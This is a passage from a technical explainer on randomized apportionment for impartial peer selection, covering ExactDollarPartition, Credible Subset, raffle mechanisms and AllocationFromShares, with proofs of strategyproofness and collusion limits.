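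If group 1 loses a seat at that step instead, the same person gains by making the step in reverse.

A strategyproof rule therefore amounts to a separate table for each group, listing the number of seats the group gets for every possible share. No table can depend on any other group.

### Why the tables cannot add up

Aziz and colleagues then show that such tables cannot round the shares and always fill exactly k seats. Take five groups and five seats. Each group's table must list either one or two seats for a share of 1.5. There are five groups and only two possible answers, so at least two groups have the same answer. Number these two groups 1 and 2, and let the shares be

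(1.5, 1.5, 0, 1, 1).

The shares add up to five, but rounding groups 1 and 2 in the same direction gives the wrong number of seats. The total is 2 + 2 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 6 if both round up and 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 4 if both round down.

The proof uses quota twice. It assumes that a share of 1.5 becomes one or two seats, and that whole-number shares stay as they are, so a group with a share of zero gets no seats and a group with a share of one gets one. Without the second assumption, a rule could give each of the five groups one seat whatever the reviews, even to a group whose share is zero. This rule would always fill five seats, and reviewers could not gain by misreporting.

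When there are at least three groups, a deterministic rule of this kind can be strategyproof only if it gives each group a fixed number of seats. In the example of the thirty researchers, suppose that some strategyproof rule always fills all three seats. Let group 2's share fall from 1.0 to 0.9 while group 1's rises by 0.1 and group 3's stays the same. Group 3 keeps its seats, so group 1 gains as many seats as group 2 loses. That number depends only on group 2's table, so it is the same whether group 1 started with a share of 0, 1.3 or anything else.

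If each increase of 0.1 in group 1's share brought it at least one more seat, the twenty increases that take its share from 0 to 2 would bring it at least twenty seats, but there are only three. The change cannot be negative either, since group 1 would then lose at least twenty seats. It must therefore be zero, and the same argument works for any smaller step. So the number of seats each group gets does not depend on its share.

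### Reading the individual reviews does not help much

A mechanism could avoid this argument by using the individual reviews as well as the shares. It would still be subject to an older theorem by Alon and colleagues, which shows that any deterministic strategyproof mechanism that selects exactly k people sometimes picks only people with no nominations while somebody else has one. Their proof counts wins and doesn't involve groups.

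Since k is smaller than n, some person Z loses when nobody nominates anyone. The argument uses only the 2^(n−1) cases in which Z nominates nobody and each of the other n − 1 people nominates either Z or nobody.

- Z has the only nominations in every case except the empty one. A mechanism that avoids the bad outcome must select Z in all of those cases, which makes 2^(n−1) − 1 wins, an odd number.
- Everyone else wins an even number of times. For each person, the cases come in pairs that differ only in that person's own vote. Strategyproofness means that the person wins in both cases of a pair or in neither.

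The wins add up to an odd number. But the mechanism selects k people in each case, so the total is k × 2^(n−1), which is even.

The proof depends on the mechanism always selecting the same number of winners. If it may select fewer than k people, the total no longer has to be even. Alon and colleagues describe a deterministic strategyproof mechanism that selects at most two people and avoids the bad outcome. Cembrano and colleagues cite later work by Bjelde and co-authors, who showed more generally that deterministic mechanisms do better if they may sometimes leave places empty.

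### A tie that only chance can break fairly

Deterministic rounding can also treat people unequally, even if nobody lies. Aziz and colleagues prove this with three groups of the same size. Everyone in group 1 prefers group 2 to group 3, everyone in group 2 prefers group 3 to group 1, and everyone in group 3 prefers group 1 to group 2.

The three groups are in the same position, so each deserves a third of a seat if there is one seat and two thirds if there are two. A deterministic rule has to give one group more or less than the others. Nothing in the reviews justifies singling out any group, so the rule would have to use the groups' names or numbers. The same happens whenever the number of seats is not a multiple of three. A lottery can give each group the same chance.

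This objection is weaker than the one about incentives, because many organisations break exact ties by an arbitrary rule, and such ties between groups are rare when reviewers give detailed grades.

### Fixing the number of winners per group

The partition mechanism accepts a fixed number of people from each group, so it can select people with no points when most of the strong candidates are in one group, as in the example with 18 people.

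Forming groups of about equal strength doesn't solve the problem, for two reasons given in an earlier paper by Aziz, Lev and colleagues, *Strategyproof Peer Selection* (2016). Finding the most balanced division is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always works. More seriously, the organisers would have to use the reviews to judge who is strong. Reviewers could then influence which group they are in and whom they compete against, so the mechanism would no longer be strategyproof.

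Balancing the groups with outside information, such as last year's results, would not cause this problem, but the balance would only be as good as that information.

### Letting the number of winners vary

The 2016 paper keeps the shares and gives up the exact total. Its mechanism, Dollar Partition, calculates the shares in the same way as ExactDollarPartition and then rounds every one of them up. If a group has fewer members than that, all of them win. In symbols, group i gets

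t_i = min(⌈s_i⌉, size of group i),

where ⌈s_i⌉ is the share rounded up. This is a separate table for each group, as strategyproofness requires. If the organisers also form the groups and assign the reviews by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, the mechanism involves no chance at all.

Rounding up adds less than one seat per group, so the number of winners is less than k + ℓ, and therefore at most k + ℓ − 1. With 25 seats and five groups, as in a simulation by Aziz and colleagues, it is at most 29.

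They suggest that a few extra winners are often acceptable, for example on a shortlist or when some winners will decline the award. That is plausible when k is much larger than the number of groups, but in small bodies rounding up can produce far too many winners. The thirty researchers with shares of 1.40, 1.45 and 0.15 would get five grants (2 + 2 + 1) when there was money for three. In the example with eight people and five seats, every share is between one and two, so both members of each two-person group win, and all eight people get seats.

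The total can also fall short if the groups are too small. Suppose those eight people give shares of 3.75, 1.25, 0 and 0. The first group deserves nearly four winners but has only two members, so there are four winners in all instead of five.

A funder with a hard limit could set its target below that limit. With four groups and a limit of 30 grants, it could run Dollar Partition with k = 27 and award between 27 and 30 grants, if the groups are large enough. It would have to accept that up to three grants might go unawarded.

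Aziz and colleagues noted in a 2016 footnote that a classical apportionment method would give the right number of winners but break strategyproofness. Their 2019 mechanism uses a lottery to achieve both.

Later designs have also accepted a variable number of winners. *PeerNomination* (2020) gives up the exact total to select winners more accurately. According to *Impartial Peer Selection*, an annotated reading list by Lev, Lyon and Mattei (2024), a newer version also gives less weight to reviewers who seem unreliable compared with others who reviewed the same people. This weighting creates another opportunity for manipulation, so the organisers have to assign the reviews according to a particular structure.

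### Sometimes selecting nobody

Kurokawa, Lev and colleagues introduced Credible Subset in *Impartial Peer Review* (2015), after the US National Science Foundation ran a pilot in which applicants each reviewed seven other proposals. Without using groups, the mechanism gives everyone who could get into the top k by lying the same chance of being selected as those already there.

1. Find the k people with the highest scores.
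2. Add everyone else who would be in the top k if they had given zero to all the people they reviewed. Call the combined set S. Its members are the *credible* candidates.
3. With probability |S|/(k + m), where |S| is the size of the set and m is the number of reviews per person, select k members of S at random.
4. Otherwise, select nobody.

The probability in step 3 never exceeds one. Each person can lower the scores of only the m others they review, so nobody can climb more than m places this way. At most m people therefore join the top k in S.

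A person's membership of S does not depend on their own review, because the test is always whether they would be in the top k after giving only zeros. But a reviewer can change how many *other* people are in S. If the mechanism always selected k members of S, a smaller S would mean better odds for everyone in it, and a credible candidate could gain by pushing a rival out. The chance of an empty result cancels this out. A credible candidate's overall chance is

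|S|/(k + m) × k/|S| = k/(k + m),

which does not depend on the size of S.

With 30 grants and seven reviews per person, even an applicant whom every reviewer ranks first wins with probability only 30/37, which leaves a 19 percent chance of getting nothing. If there are no credible candidates outside the top 30, all of that risk comes from the mechanism selecting nobody. If there are seven such candidates, the mechanism always selects someone, but seven of the 37 lose at random.

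Aziz and colleagues write that Credible Subset stops being strategyproof if it can no longer return an empty set. This is true of the simple fix of skipping step 4 and always selecting k people. With |S| = 33, a credible candidate would then win with probability 30/33, or 90.9 percent, and pushing one rival out of S would raise this to 93.8 percent. Kurokawa and colleagues consider this incentive weak and think one could perhaps ignore it in practice.

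They also point out that the empty result is avoidable. Each credible candidate only needs to win with probability k/(k + m), and a lottery over smaller sets can achieve this. If S has exactly 30 members, 30/37 of them is 24.3 people, so the mechanism could select 24 members at random about 68 percent of the time and 25 the rest of the time. Cembrano and colleagues note that such a lottery always exists when the individual chances add up to at most k. For a funder, the lottery is much better than sometimes awarding no grants, but it still leaves five or six of the 30 grants unawarded.

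Lev and colleagues also mention replacing the empty result with a default that does not depend on the reviews. The default cannot be a random draw among all the applicants, because applicants could then gain by making S smaller, which would make the extra draw more likely.

Mechanisms that don't partition the applicants also can't avoid some loss of quality. Kurokawa and colleagues measure quality by the total score the winners would get if everyone honestly reviewed everyone. By this measure, Credible Subset achieves on average at least k/(k + m) of what the top-k rule would achieve with honest reviews. They prove that when k = m² and the number of applicants is large, no impartial mechanism can guarantee a noticeably better fraction.

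### Drawing winners one at a time

A raffle seems to avoid the rounding problem. The Dollar Raffle, which Aziz and colleagues discuss in both papers, divides one dollar among individual candidates instead of groups. Each candidate's share of the dollar depends only on other people's reviews and equals their chance of being drawn. The mechanism keeps drawing until it has k different winners.

This raffle is strategyproof with one winner but not with two or more, because drawing someone who has already won doesn't count. Ignoring repeat draws has the same effect as removing each winner and scaling up the remaining chances to add up to one. A reviewer cannot change their own fraction of the dollar, but they can influence how large a fraction is removed with the first winner, which changes their own chance of winning a later draw.

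Aziz and colleagues show this with three candidates, b1, b2 and b3, and two prizes. In the simplest version, they are the only participants. If each candidate splits their point equally between the other two, each receives a third of the dollar and wins a prize with probability 2/3.

Now b3 gives the whole point to b1. The fractions become 1/2 for b1, 1/6 for b2 and, as before, 1/3 for b3. There are three ways for b3 to win:

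- b3 comes first, with probability 1/3.
- b1 comes first and b3 second. This has probability 1/2 × (1/3)/(1/2) = 1/3, because only half of the dollar is left after b1 wins and b3 has two thirds of it.
- b2 comes first and b3 second. This has probability 1/6 × (1/3)/(5/6) = 1/15.

The total is 11/15, or about 73 percent, up from 67 percent.

| Candidate | Chance of a prize, honest review | Chance of a prize, false review |
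|---|---|---|
| b1 | 66.7% | 85.0% |
| b2 | 66.7% | 41.7% |
| b3 | 66.7% | 73.3% |

A reviewer benefits from supporting a strong rival, since that rival will probably win anyway and then take a large part of the dollar out of the raffle. This is the reverse of the usual temptation to mark down the strongest competitors.

The gain shrinks quickly as the number of reviewers grows. If 27 other reviewers divide their points equally among the same three candidates, b3's false review raises b3's own chance by only about 0.06 percentage points. The raffle's larger problem is the quality of the winners, since anyone with even a tiny fraction of the dollar can win.

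This problem extends beyond the raffle. Aziz and colleagues argue that almost any strategyproof single-winner mechanism stops being strategyproof if it is run several times, with the winner removed after each run. The exceptions are mechanisms in which the reviews have no influence, mechanisms in which one person decides everything, and mixtures of the two.

Each draw in the Dollar Partition Raffle picks group j with probability x_j, its fraction of all the points, and the best remaining member of that group wins. In 2019, Aziz and colleagues stated that this raffle also fails to be strategyproof whenever k is greater than one and less than n. But their example removes a group from the raffle after it has been drawn once, which happens only if the group has a single member. The 2016 paper gives a more precise condition, that the raffle is strategyproof as long as k is smaller than the smallest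 group. No group can then run out of members, so the probabilities never need rescaling. Every draw picks group j with probability x_j, which members of group j cannot change.

With groups of ten and three grants, the thirty researchers could therefore use this raffle safely. It always awards exactly three grants, and each group's average number of grants equals its share. But it can violate quota. Group 1 has a share of 1.40 grants but would get none about 15 percent of the time and all three about 10 percent of the time. Group 3, with a share of 0.15, would get all three once in 8,000 raffles.

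## A lottery that keeps every expected share exact

Unlike the Dollar Partition Raffle, a rounding lottery both satisfies quota and gives each group its exact share on average. Together, these two properties make ExactDollarPartition strategyproof.

### A group's share fixes its odds

Suppose a group with a share of 1.40 gets two seats with probability p and one seat otherwise. It gets 1 + p seats on average, which equals 1.40 only if p is 0.40. Any rounding lottery must therefore round the group up 40 percent of the time, whatever the other groups' shares are. In general, it rounds each group up with a probability equal to the group's residue.

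A person's chance of winning then depends on two numbers, the group's share s_i and the person's rank q within the group:

chance = s_i − (q − 1), cut off below at 0 and above at 1.

If a group's share is 1.40, its top-ranked person wins for certain, the second-ranked person wins with probability 0.40, and nobody else in the group can win. Reviewers cannot change their own group's share or their own rank (see the first section), so they cannot change their own chance of winning.

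Aziz and colleagues prove this for their own lottery, AllocationFromShares, but the proof works for every rounding lottery. *Sampford Apportionment Satisfies Threshold Monotonicity* (Aziz, Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) makes the general point that quota and exact expected shares determine the distribution of each party's seats, but not how different parties' seats are correlated.

For the thirty researchers, the false review that won the runner-up in group 1 a grant under Hamilton's method now has this effect:

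| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with the honest review | 1.40 | 1.45 | 0.15 |
| Chance of rounding up | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| Share with the false review | 1.40 | 1.35 | 0.25 |
| Chance of rounding up | 40% | 35% | 25% |

The runner-up in group 2 loses ten percentage points, and the top person in group 3 gains them. The runner-up in group 1, who wrote the review, gains nothing.

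This remains true if a review changes the number of residual seats. With shares of 1.40, 1.05 and 0.55, there is one residual seat. If someone in group 1 moves 0.1 of a seat from group 2 to group 3, the shares become 1.40, 0.95 and 0.65, and there are two residual seats. Group 1's share still rounds up 40 percent of the time.

Exact averages alone would not preserve incentives. A group with a share of 1.40 could get two seats 70 percent of the time and none otherwise, which also averages 1.40 but gives the runner-up a 70 percent chance of winning. If the other groups' shares determined which of the two distributions applied, the runner-up would have a reason to misreport.

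Quota alone isn't enough either. A simple way to assign the residual seats is to draw groups one at a time, with odds proportional to their residues, skipping groups already drawn. Aziz's short survey, *Randomized Apportionment Methods for Exact Proportional Representation* (2025), points out that this draw does not round each group up with the right probability. Suppose four groups with residues of 0.5 compete for two residual seats, so each has a 50 percent chance. If a reviewer in group 1 moves 0.1 of a seat from group 3 to group 2, group 1's chance rises to about 50.3 percent. The gain is small, but the mechanism is no longer strategyproof.

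With three or more groups, a strategyproof lottery that uses only the shares and satisfies quota must give each group exactly its share on average. As with deterministic rules, each group's odds can depend only on its own share. If group 1's share rises by 0.1 and group 2's falls by 0.1, group 1's average number of seats must rise by as much as group 2's falls, whatever group 1's starting share. The average therefore grows with the share at the same constant rate in every group. A group with a share of zero gets no seats, and the averages must add up to k, so each average must equal the share. A lottery that favoured groups with large residues, perhaps to select better candidates, would bring back the incentive to misreport.

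Deterministic rounding failed because each group needed its own table of seats, and the tables could not always add up to k. With a lottery, each table lists odds instead, and the average seat counts add up to k because the shares do. This doesn't prove that a lottery can fill exactly k seats in every draw, but AllocationFromShares shows how to do it.

### How AllocationFromShares works

AllocationFromShares makes a list of possible allocations, gives each one a probability, and draws one of them. (Aziz's survey calls it the Careful Sliding Method.)

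The method is easier to follow with two numbers for each group. A group's *need* is the probability with which the lottery must still round it up, and its *slack* is the probability with which the lottery may still round it down. A group with a residue of 0.3 starts with a need of 0.3 and a slack of 0.7. If the method adds an allocation with probability 0.1 to the list, the group's need falls by 0.1 if that allocation rounds the group up, and its slack falls by 0.1 if not.

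1. Round every share down and count the residual seats.
2. Sort the groups by residue, from smallest to largest.
3. Starting from the smallest residue, round up as many groups as there are residual seats. These groups form the *window*.
4. Compare the need of the lowest group with the slack of the highest group. The smaller of these two numbers is the probability of this allocation.
5. If the need was smaller, the lowest group is finished. All later allocations round it down, and the window slides up by one place.
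6. Otherwise, the highest group is finished. All later allocations round it up, and the window shrinks by one place because this group now takes one of the residual seats.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 with the unfinished groups until the window is empty. The last allocation rounds up only the groups finished in step 6, and it gets all the remaining probability.
8. Draw one allocation from the list.

Aziz and colleagues illustrate this with five groups and eight seats. The shares, already in order of residue, are

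(1.1, 2.1, 1.3, 1.7, 1.8).

Rounding down fills six seats and leaves two residual seats.

| Groups rounded up | Need of the lowest group | Slack of the highest group | Allocation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.1 (group 1) | 0.2 (group 5) | 2, 3, 1, 1, 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 (group 2) | 0.1 (group 5) | 1, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.3 (group 3) | 0.1 (group 5) | 1, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 0.1 |
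| 3 and 5 | 0.2 (group 3) | 0.2 (group 4) | 1, 2, 2, 1, 2 | 0.2 |
| 4 and 5 | – | – | 1, 2, 1, 2, 2 | 0.6 |

The window starts with groups 1 and 2, which each have a residue of 0.1. The first allocation gets probability 0.1, which meets both groups' needs. Because group 2 has no need left, the next allocation gets probability zero, and the window slides on to groups 3 and 4.

Group 5 now sets the limit. Its residue is 0.8, so the lottery may round it down with a total probability of only 0.2. The first allocation used half of that, and the third uses the rest. From then on, group 5 always gets one of the two residual seats, and the window has room for only one group.

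In the fourth row, group 3's need equals group 4's slack. After this allocation, group 3 must always round down and group 4 must always round up. Only one allocation meets both conditions, and it gets the remaining 0.6.

Adding up the probabilities confirms the result. The lottery rounds up group 3 with probability 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, group 4 with 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 and group 5 with 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. It rounds up groups 1 and 2 only in the first allocation, which has probability 0.1.

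The published paper contains two errors that matter to anyone using the method. Its final list gives the second allocation a probability of 0.1, which would make the probabilities add up to 1.1. The text of the example correctly gives it zero. The pseudocode also shrinks the window too early, before it records which groups the current allocation rounds up. A program that followed it literally would give groups 3 and 4 averages of 1.2 and 1.8 instead of 1.3 and 1.7.

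### Why the probabilities come out right

The method would fail if it rounded some group up or down too often, or if it ran out of groups to round up. Aziz and colleagues prove that neither can happen, and a slightly simplified version of their proof follows.

Every group in the window has a residue at least as large as the lowest group's. The window slides upwards without skipping any group, so every earlier allocation that rounded up one of these groups also rounded up the lowest one. The lowest group therefore has the smallest need in the window. The allocation's probability never exceeds that need, so no group in the window is rounded up too often.

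The same reasoning works in reverse for the unfinished groups above the window. The highest of them has the largest residue and has rounded down at least as often as any of the others, so it has the least slack. The allocation's probability never exceeds that slack.

The method would run out of groups if the window had α places and only α unfinished groups remained, some of which still had to round down. Suppose α + 1 groups are unfinished, and let R be the total probability left to assign.

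- For each unfinished group, need and slack add up to R, because every remaining allocation rounds it either up or down.
- The needs of all the unfinished groups add up to αR, because each remaining allocation has to round up exactly α of them.
- If the lowest group has a need of d, the other α groups have a total need of αR − d. Their total slack is therefore αR − (αR − d) = d.

The highest group's slack is part of this total, so that slack is at most d. The method therefore finishes the highest group instead of the lowest, which reduces both the number of unfinished groups and the size of the window. In the example, this happens in the fourth row, where one place remains for groups 3 and 4.

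At the end, every group but the last rounds up with probability equal to its residue. The last group does too, because every allocation rounds up the same number of groups and the residues add up to that number.

Each allocation on the list finishes at least one group, so with ℓ groups the list has at most ℓ allocations. This is far fewer than the number of possible allocations. With 50 groups and 25 residual seats, there are about 126 trillion ways to choose which groups to round up, but AllocationFromShares needs at most 50 of them. Organisers can publish the whole list before the draw, and anyone can check the averages by hand. (Aziz and colleagues also suggest using the short list for repeated selections, which the section on adding seats discusses.)

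### How much is left to luck

Every draw selects exactly k winners, as long as no group is too small to fill its seats. In a group with a share of 7.6, the top seven people win for certain, the eighth wins with probability 0.6 and the rest lose. The draw therefore affects at most one person per group, or at most four people when 130 applicants in four groups compete for 30 grants. It decides at most three of those grants, because the fractional parts of four shares always add up to less than four.

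Support from others never reduces a person's chance of winning. When a reviewer moves points to someone, that person's rank can only improve. Their group's share grows if the points come from a member of another group, and otherwise stays the same. Aziz and colleagues call this property monotonicity.

The lottery also avoids the sudden jumps of deterministic rounding. As a group's share rises from 0.99 to 1.01, its top person's chance of winning rises from 99 to 100 percent, and its runner-up's rises from zero to 1 percent.

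### Truthful in chances, but not in every draw

The proof of strategyproofness concerns a reviewer's chance of winning before the draw. Somebody who already knew the result of the draw could still gain by lying. To see this, suppose the organisers choose an allocation with a random number between 0 and 1. AllocationFromShares lists the allocations in order of residue, so the thirty researchers' spare grant goes to these groups:

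| Group that gets the spare grant | Random number, honest review | Random number, false review |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.15 to 0.55 | 0.60 to 1 |
| Group 2 | 0.55 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.60 |
| Group 3 | 0 to 0.15 | 0 to 0.25 |

The false review gives group 1 the largest residue, which moves the group to the end of the list. Its range shifts but is still 0.40 wide. Lying would win the runner-up in group 1 a grant if the number was 0.7, but lose them the grant if it was 0.3. Without knowing the number, they have a 40 percent chance whether or not they lie.

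Monotonicity has the same limit. If group 1's share rises to 1.50 at group 2's expense, group 1's range becomes 0.50 to 1. With a random number of 0.3, group 1 would then lose the spare grant even though its share has grown.

Alon and colleagues call a mechanism *universally strategyproof* if nobody can gain by lying even when they know the outcome of every random choice. Their partition mechanism has this stronger property because, once the groups and their seat numbers are fixed, people can influence only who wins in other groups. ExactDollarPartition is strategyproof only *in expectation*. It remains strategyproof if reviewers know the random division into groups, but not if they also know the random number used for rounding.

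In principle, the organisers can solve this by drawing the number after the reviews are in. Gölz and colleagues describe how, in apportionment, a state could deliberately undercount its population, wait for the draw, and reveal the true count only if this would win it a seat. Correa, Gölz and colleagues (2024), in *Monotone Randomized Apportionment*, consider such scenarios artificial, because they require the votes or the house size to change after the draw.

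In peer selection, late reviews and appeals could cause the same problem. If the organisers correct a review after the draw and keep the old random number, reviewers who know the result can tell which corrections would help them. If they draw a new number, everyone who narrowly lost has a reason to ask for a correction. The safest policy is to settle all disputes about the reviews before the draw.

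A cleverer lottery could not remove this limitation. Once the random number is known, a rounding lottery is a deterministic rule. If nobody can gain from lying under that rule, and it always fills k seats, then with three or more groups it must give each group a fixed number of seats, as the previous section showed. If this were true for every random number, each group's average number of seats would also be fixed, but exact expected shares require that average to change with the reviews. So no lottery over strategyproof deterministic rounding rules can have exact expected shares. This is an inference from the deterministic result, and Aziz and colleagues do not state it. Like that result, it assumes that the rounding rule uses only the shares.

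Organisers therefore have to choose between fixed seats for each group and exact expected shares. Fixed seats are safe even if the random numbers leak, but they ignore differences in strength between the groups. Exact expected shares take account of these differences but require a draw that nobody can predict. For most funders, keeping a random number secret until the reviews are in is probably easier than dealing with the differences that fixed seats ignore.

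### Collusion within a group and across groups

People in the same group cannot help one another by coordinating their reviews, because none of them can change the group's share or anyone's rank within it. Aziz and colleagues therefore suggest grouping together people who might collude, such as those with conflicts of interest.

This also prevents some favouritism. Olckers and Walsh cite a study in which entrepreneurs competing for loans gave biased reports in favour of friends and family. If two relatives are in the same group, neither can affect the other's chance. But the organisers have to know about the relationship, and a large circle of friends may not fit into one group.

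People in different groups can still trade favours. Suppose the thirty researchers' groups have honest shares of 1.40, 1.30 and 0.30, and the runners-up in groups 1 and 2 both think that the top person in group 3 deserves their whole point. The two runners-up agree to give their points to each other instead.

| | Runner-up in group 1 | Runner-up in group 2 | Top person in group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
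| Chance with honest reviews | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Chance after the trade | 50% | 40% | 10% |

Strategyproofness does not discourage this trade. A runner-up's review has no effect on their own chance of winning, so they lose nothing by keeping the promise and would gain nothing by breaking it.

The table assumes that the extra points don't change anyone's rank. If they do, the gain can be much larger. The n reviewers hand out n points to n people, so the average person receives one point in total. A single colluder who gives somebody a whole point could therefore lift them from the middle of a group to the top, and raise their chance of a grant from zero to certainty.

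ExactDollarPartition shares this weakness with every mechanism that guarantees much better results than a random draw. A mechanism is *group strategyproof* if no set of people can misreport together in a way that improves the chances of all of them. Alon and colleagues prove that no group strategyproof mechanism for choosing k of n people can guarantee more than k/(n − 1) of the nominations held by the k most popular people. A random choice already achieves k/n on average. With thirty people and three grants, these fractions are 10.3 and 10 percent.

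The proof needs only two colluders.

1. Start with no nominations. Everyone's chances add up to k, so at least two people, i and j, each have a chance of at most k/(n − 1).
2. Let i and j nominate each other. If both of their chances rose, they could gain by colluding, so at least one of them, say i, still has a chance of at most k/(n − 1).
3. Let i withdraw the nomination of j. This cannot change i's own chance. Now i has the only nomination, but the mechanism selects i with probability at most k/(n − 1).

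Organisers can make such deals harder by assigning the reviews at random. With 130 applicants in four groups and seven reviews each, a reviewer has about a 7 percent chance of being assigned any particular applicant from another group, and two applicants from different groups have only about a 0.5 percent chance of being assigned each other. But friends may not need to review each other, because a reviewer can also help a friend by giving the whole point to somebody who already ranks above the friend in the friend's group. With 30 grants, this can raise the group's share by up to 0.23 of a seat and, if the friend is next in line for a seat, the friend's chance of getting it by up to 23 percentage points.

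## Different lotteries with the same expected shares

Exact expected shares determine how often each group rounds up, but not which groups round up together. Suppose four groups have a residue of 0.5 each and there are two residual seats. In one lottery, a coin toss decides whether groups 1 and 2 or groups 3 and 4 round up. In another, each of the six possible pairs is equally likely to round up. Each group has a 50 percent chance in both lotteries, so reviewers have no reason to misreport. But if groups 1 and 2 contain all the physicists, the coin toss gives physics either two extra grants or none.

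Sometimes there is only one possible lottery. Grimmett, in *Stochastic apportionment* (2004), points out that this happens when there is one residual seat, or when all but one of the groups with fractional shares must round up. The thirty researchers and the eight-person example each have a single residual seat, so every rounding lottery gives them the same odds. In general, if f groups have fractional shares and there are α residual seats, a lottery assigns a probability to each of the C(f, α) ways to choose α groups out of f. The residues impose f equations on these probabilities, which leaves up to

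C(f, α) − f

free choices. With four groups and two residual seats, that is 6 − 4 = 2.

### The same problem in survey sampling

Statisticians solve this problem when they choose which farms to visit for a survey. Suppose they must choose exactly two different farms in a region of 300 hectares, with each farm's chance of a visit proportional to its size. A farm of 60 hectares then needs a chance of 2 × 60/300 = 0.4. A farm's chance of a visit corresponds to a group's residue, and the number of visits corresponds to the number of residual seats.

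The unequal chances let the statisticians estimate the region's total harvest. If the 60-hectare farm harvests 240 tonnes, they count it as 240/0.4 = 600 tonnes when they visit it and as zero when they don't, so on average it contributes its true harvest of 240 tonnes. Correa and colleagues note that a standard book on the subject lists 50 ways to draw such samples, though some work only for samples of two or match the target chances only approximately.

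The estimate's typical error depends on how often each pair of farms appears in the sample together. Statisticians therefore studied pairs closely, but according to Correa and colleagues they paid little attention to larger sets. Larger sets matter in a parliament because a coalition may consist of four or five parties.

*In Search of the Most Balanced Sampling Design* (2026) treats the choice of lottery as an optimisation problem. It lists every possible sample, gives each one a penalty, and looks for the probabilities that meet the targets with the lowest average penalty. In a survey, the penalty measures how badly a sample estimates quantities that are already known. A funder could instead penalise giving both residual seats to the same field. The number of possible samples grows so quickly that the exact optimum can't be computed for large populations, so the paper proposes an approximation.

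### Grimmett's method

Grimmett proposed the following lottery for the US House of Representatives.

1. Put the groups in a random order.
2. Give each group its share rounded down.
3. Draw the residues as intervals on a line, end to end, starting at zero. The last interval ends at α, the number of residual seats.
4. Pick a random number u between 0 and 1, and mark the points u, u + 1, u + 2 and so on up to the end of the line.
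5. Round up every group whose interval contains a mark.

(Grimmett keeps the marks at the whole numbers and shifts the intervals, which has the same effect.)

There are always α marks, and no interval is long enough to contain two of them, so exactly α groups round up. An interval of length 0.3 contains a mark for 30 percent of the values of u, wherever it lies on the line.

The example for AllocationFromShares had shares of 1.1, 2.1, 1.3, 1.7 and 1.8. With the shares in that order, the intervals end at 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.2 and 2.

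| Random number u | Groups rounded up | Allocation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 1 and 4 | 2, 2, 1, 2, 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 2 and 4 | 1, 3, 1, 2, 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 and 5 | 1, 2, 2, 1, 2 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 4 and 5 | 1, 2, 1, 2, 2 | 0.5 |

Statisticians call steps 3 to 5 *systematic sampling*. Using it with a random order is much older than Grimmett's paper. In *Sampling with Unequal Probabilities and without Replacement* (1962), Hartley and Rao already called it well known.

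Grimmett shuffles the groups because neighbours on the line affect each other. In the example, groups 1 and 2 can never both round up, because their adjacent intervals together cover only 0.2. If the states were in alphabetical order, Alabama's seats would depend more on Alaska's than on Maine's, which Grimmett considers hard to justify.

Shuffling does not make every combination possible. Suppose five groups have residues of 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, and there are two residual seats. The two small groups can both round up only if their intervals start between 0.9 and 1.1 apart. With none, one, two or three of the large groups between them, they start 0.1, 0.7, 1.3 or 1.9 apart, so no order lets both round up.

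The method also assumes that no group has a guaranteed minimum. The US Constitution gives every state at least one seat, so if some states have shares below one, the others must get less than their shares on average. According to Grimmett's figures, four states had shares below one in 2000. Scaling down the other states' shares to give these four a full seat each lowers Pennsylvania's from 19.013 to 18.999. Pennsylvania then gets only 18 seats with probability 0.001, which also violates quota. Peer selection would have the same problem if every group were guaranteed a winner.

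### Is a continuous random number a drawback?

In their 2019 paper, Aziz and colleagues object that Grimmett's method relies on a continuous random number. They argue that it therefore gives an organisation no list of allocations to rotate through in the right proportions. They add that computers can only approximate continuous numbers, which might compromise strategyproofness.

But the table above is such a list. Once the order is fixed, only a few allocations are possible, and *Best-of-Both-Worlds Proportionality in Structured Committee Elections* (Avramidis, de Berg and Schmidt-Kraepelin, 2026) shows how to find their probabilities. The method adds up the residues from the start of the line and takes the fractional part of each running total. In the example, the running totals are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.2 and 2, so the fractional parts are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. These cut the range from 0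 to 1 into pieces of length 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, which are the probabilities of the four allocations. The last running total is always a whole number, so ℓ groups produce at most ℓ − 1 cuts and ℓ allocations, the same limit as for AllocationFromShares.

The objection does apply if the organisers reshuffle the groups for every draw, because the complete list must then cover every order. They can avoid this by drawing the order once and publishing it with the short list. Reviewers gain nothing from knowing the order, because the expected shares are exact in every order.

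The worry about computers applies equally to AllocationFromShares, which also needs a random number to pick an allocation from its list. Either method can be exact if the grades are whole numbers, because all the probabilities are then fractions and the organisers can draw a random whole number between 1 and a common denominator. Gölz and colleagues reply that a lottery designed for repeated selections (described in the next section) would limit the fluctuations better than rotating through a list.

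### Pipage rounding

*Pipage rounding*, which statisticians call the pivotal method, processes the groups two at a time. Each group's value starts as its residue.

1. Take the first two groups whose values are still strictly between 0 and 1. Call the values a and b.
2. If a + b is at most 1, one group takes the whole sum and the other drops to 0. The group with value a takes the sum with probability a/(a + b).
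3. If a + b is more than 1, one group rises to 1 and the other keeps the remainder, a + b − 1. The group with value a rises to 1 with probability (1 − b)/(2 − a − b).
4. Repeat until every value is 0 or 1, and round up the groups with value 1.

Neither kind of contest changes a group's average value. In step 2, the group with value a ends up with a + b with probability a/(a + b) and 0 otherwise, so its average is a. In step 3, it keeps at least a + b − 1 and gains 2 − a − b more with probability (1 − b)/(2 − a − b), so its average is (a + b − 1) + (1 − b) = a. Each group's final value is 0 or 1 and its average is still the group's residue, so the group rounds up with the right probability. Every contest settles at least one group, so ℓ groups need fewer than ℓ contests.

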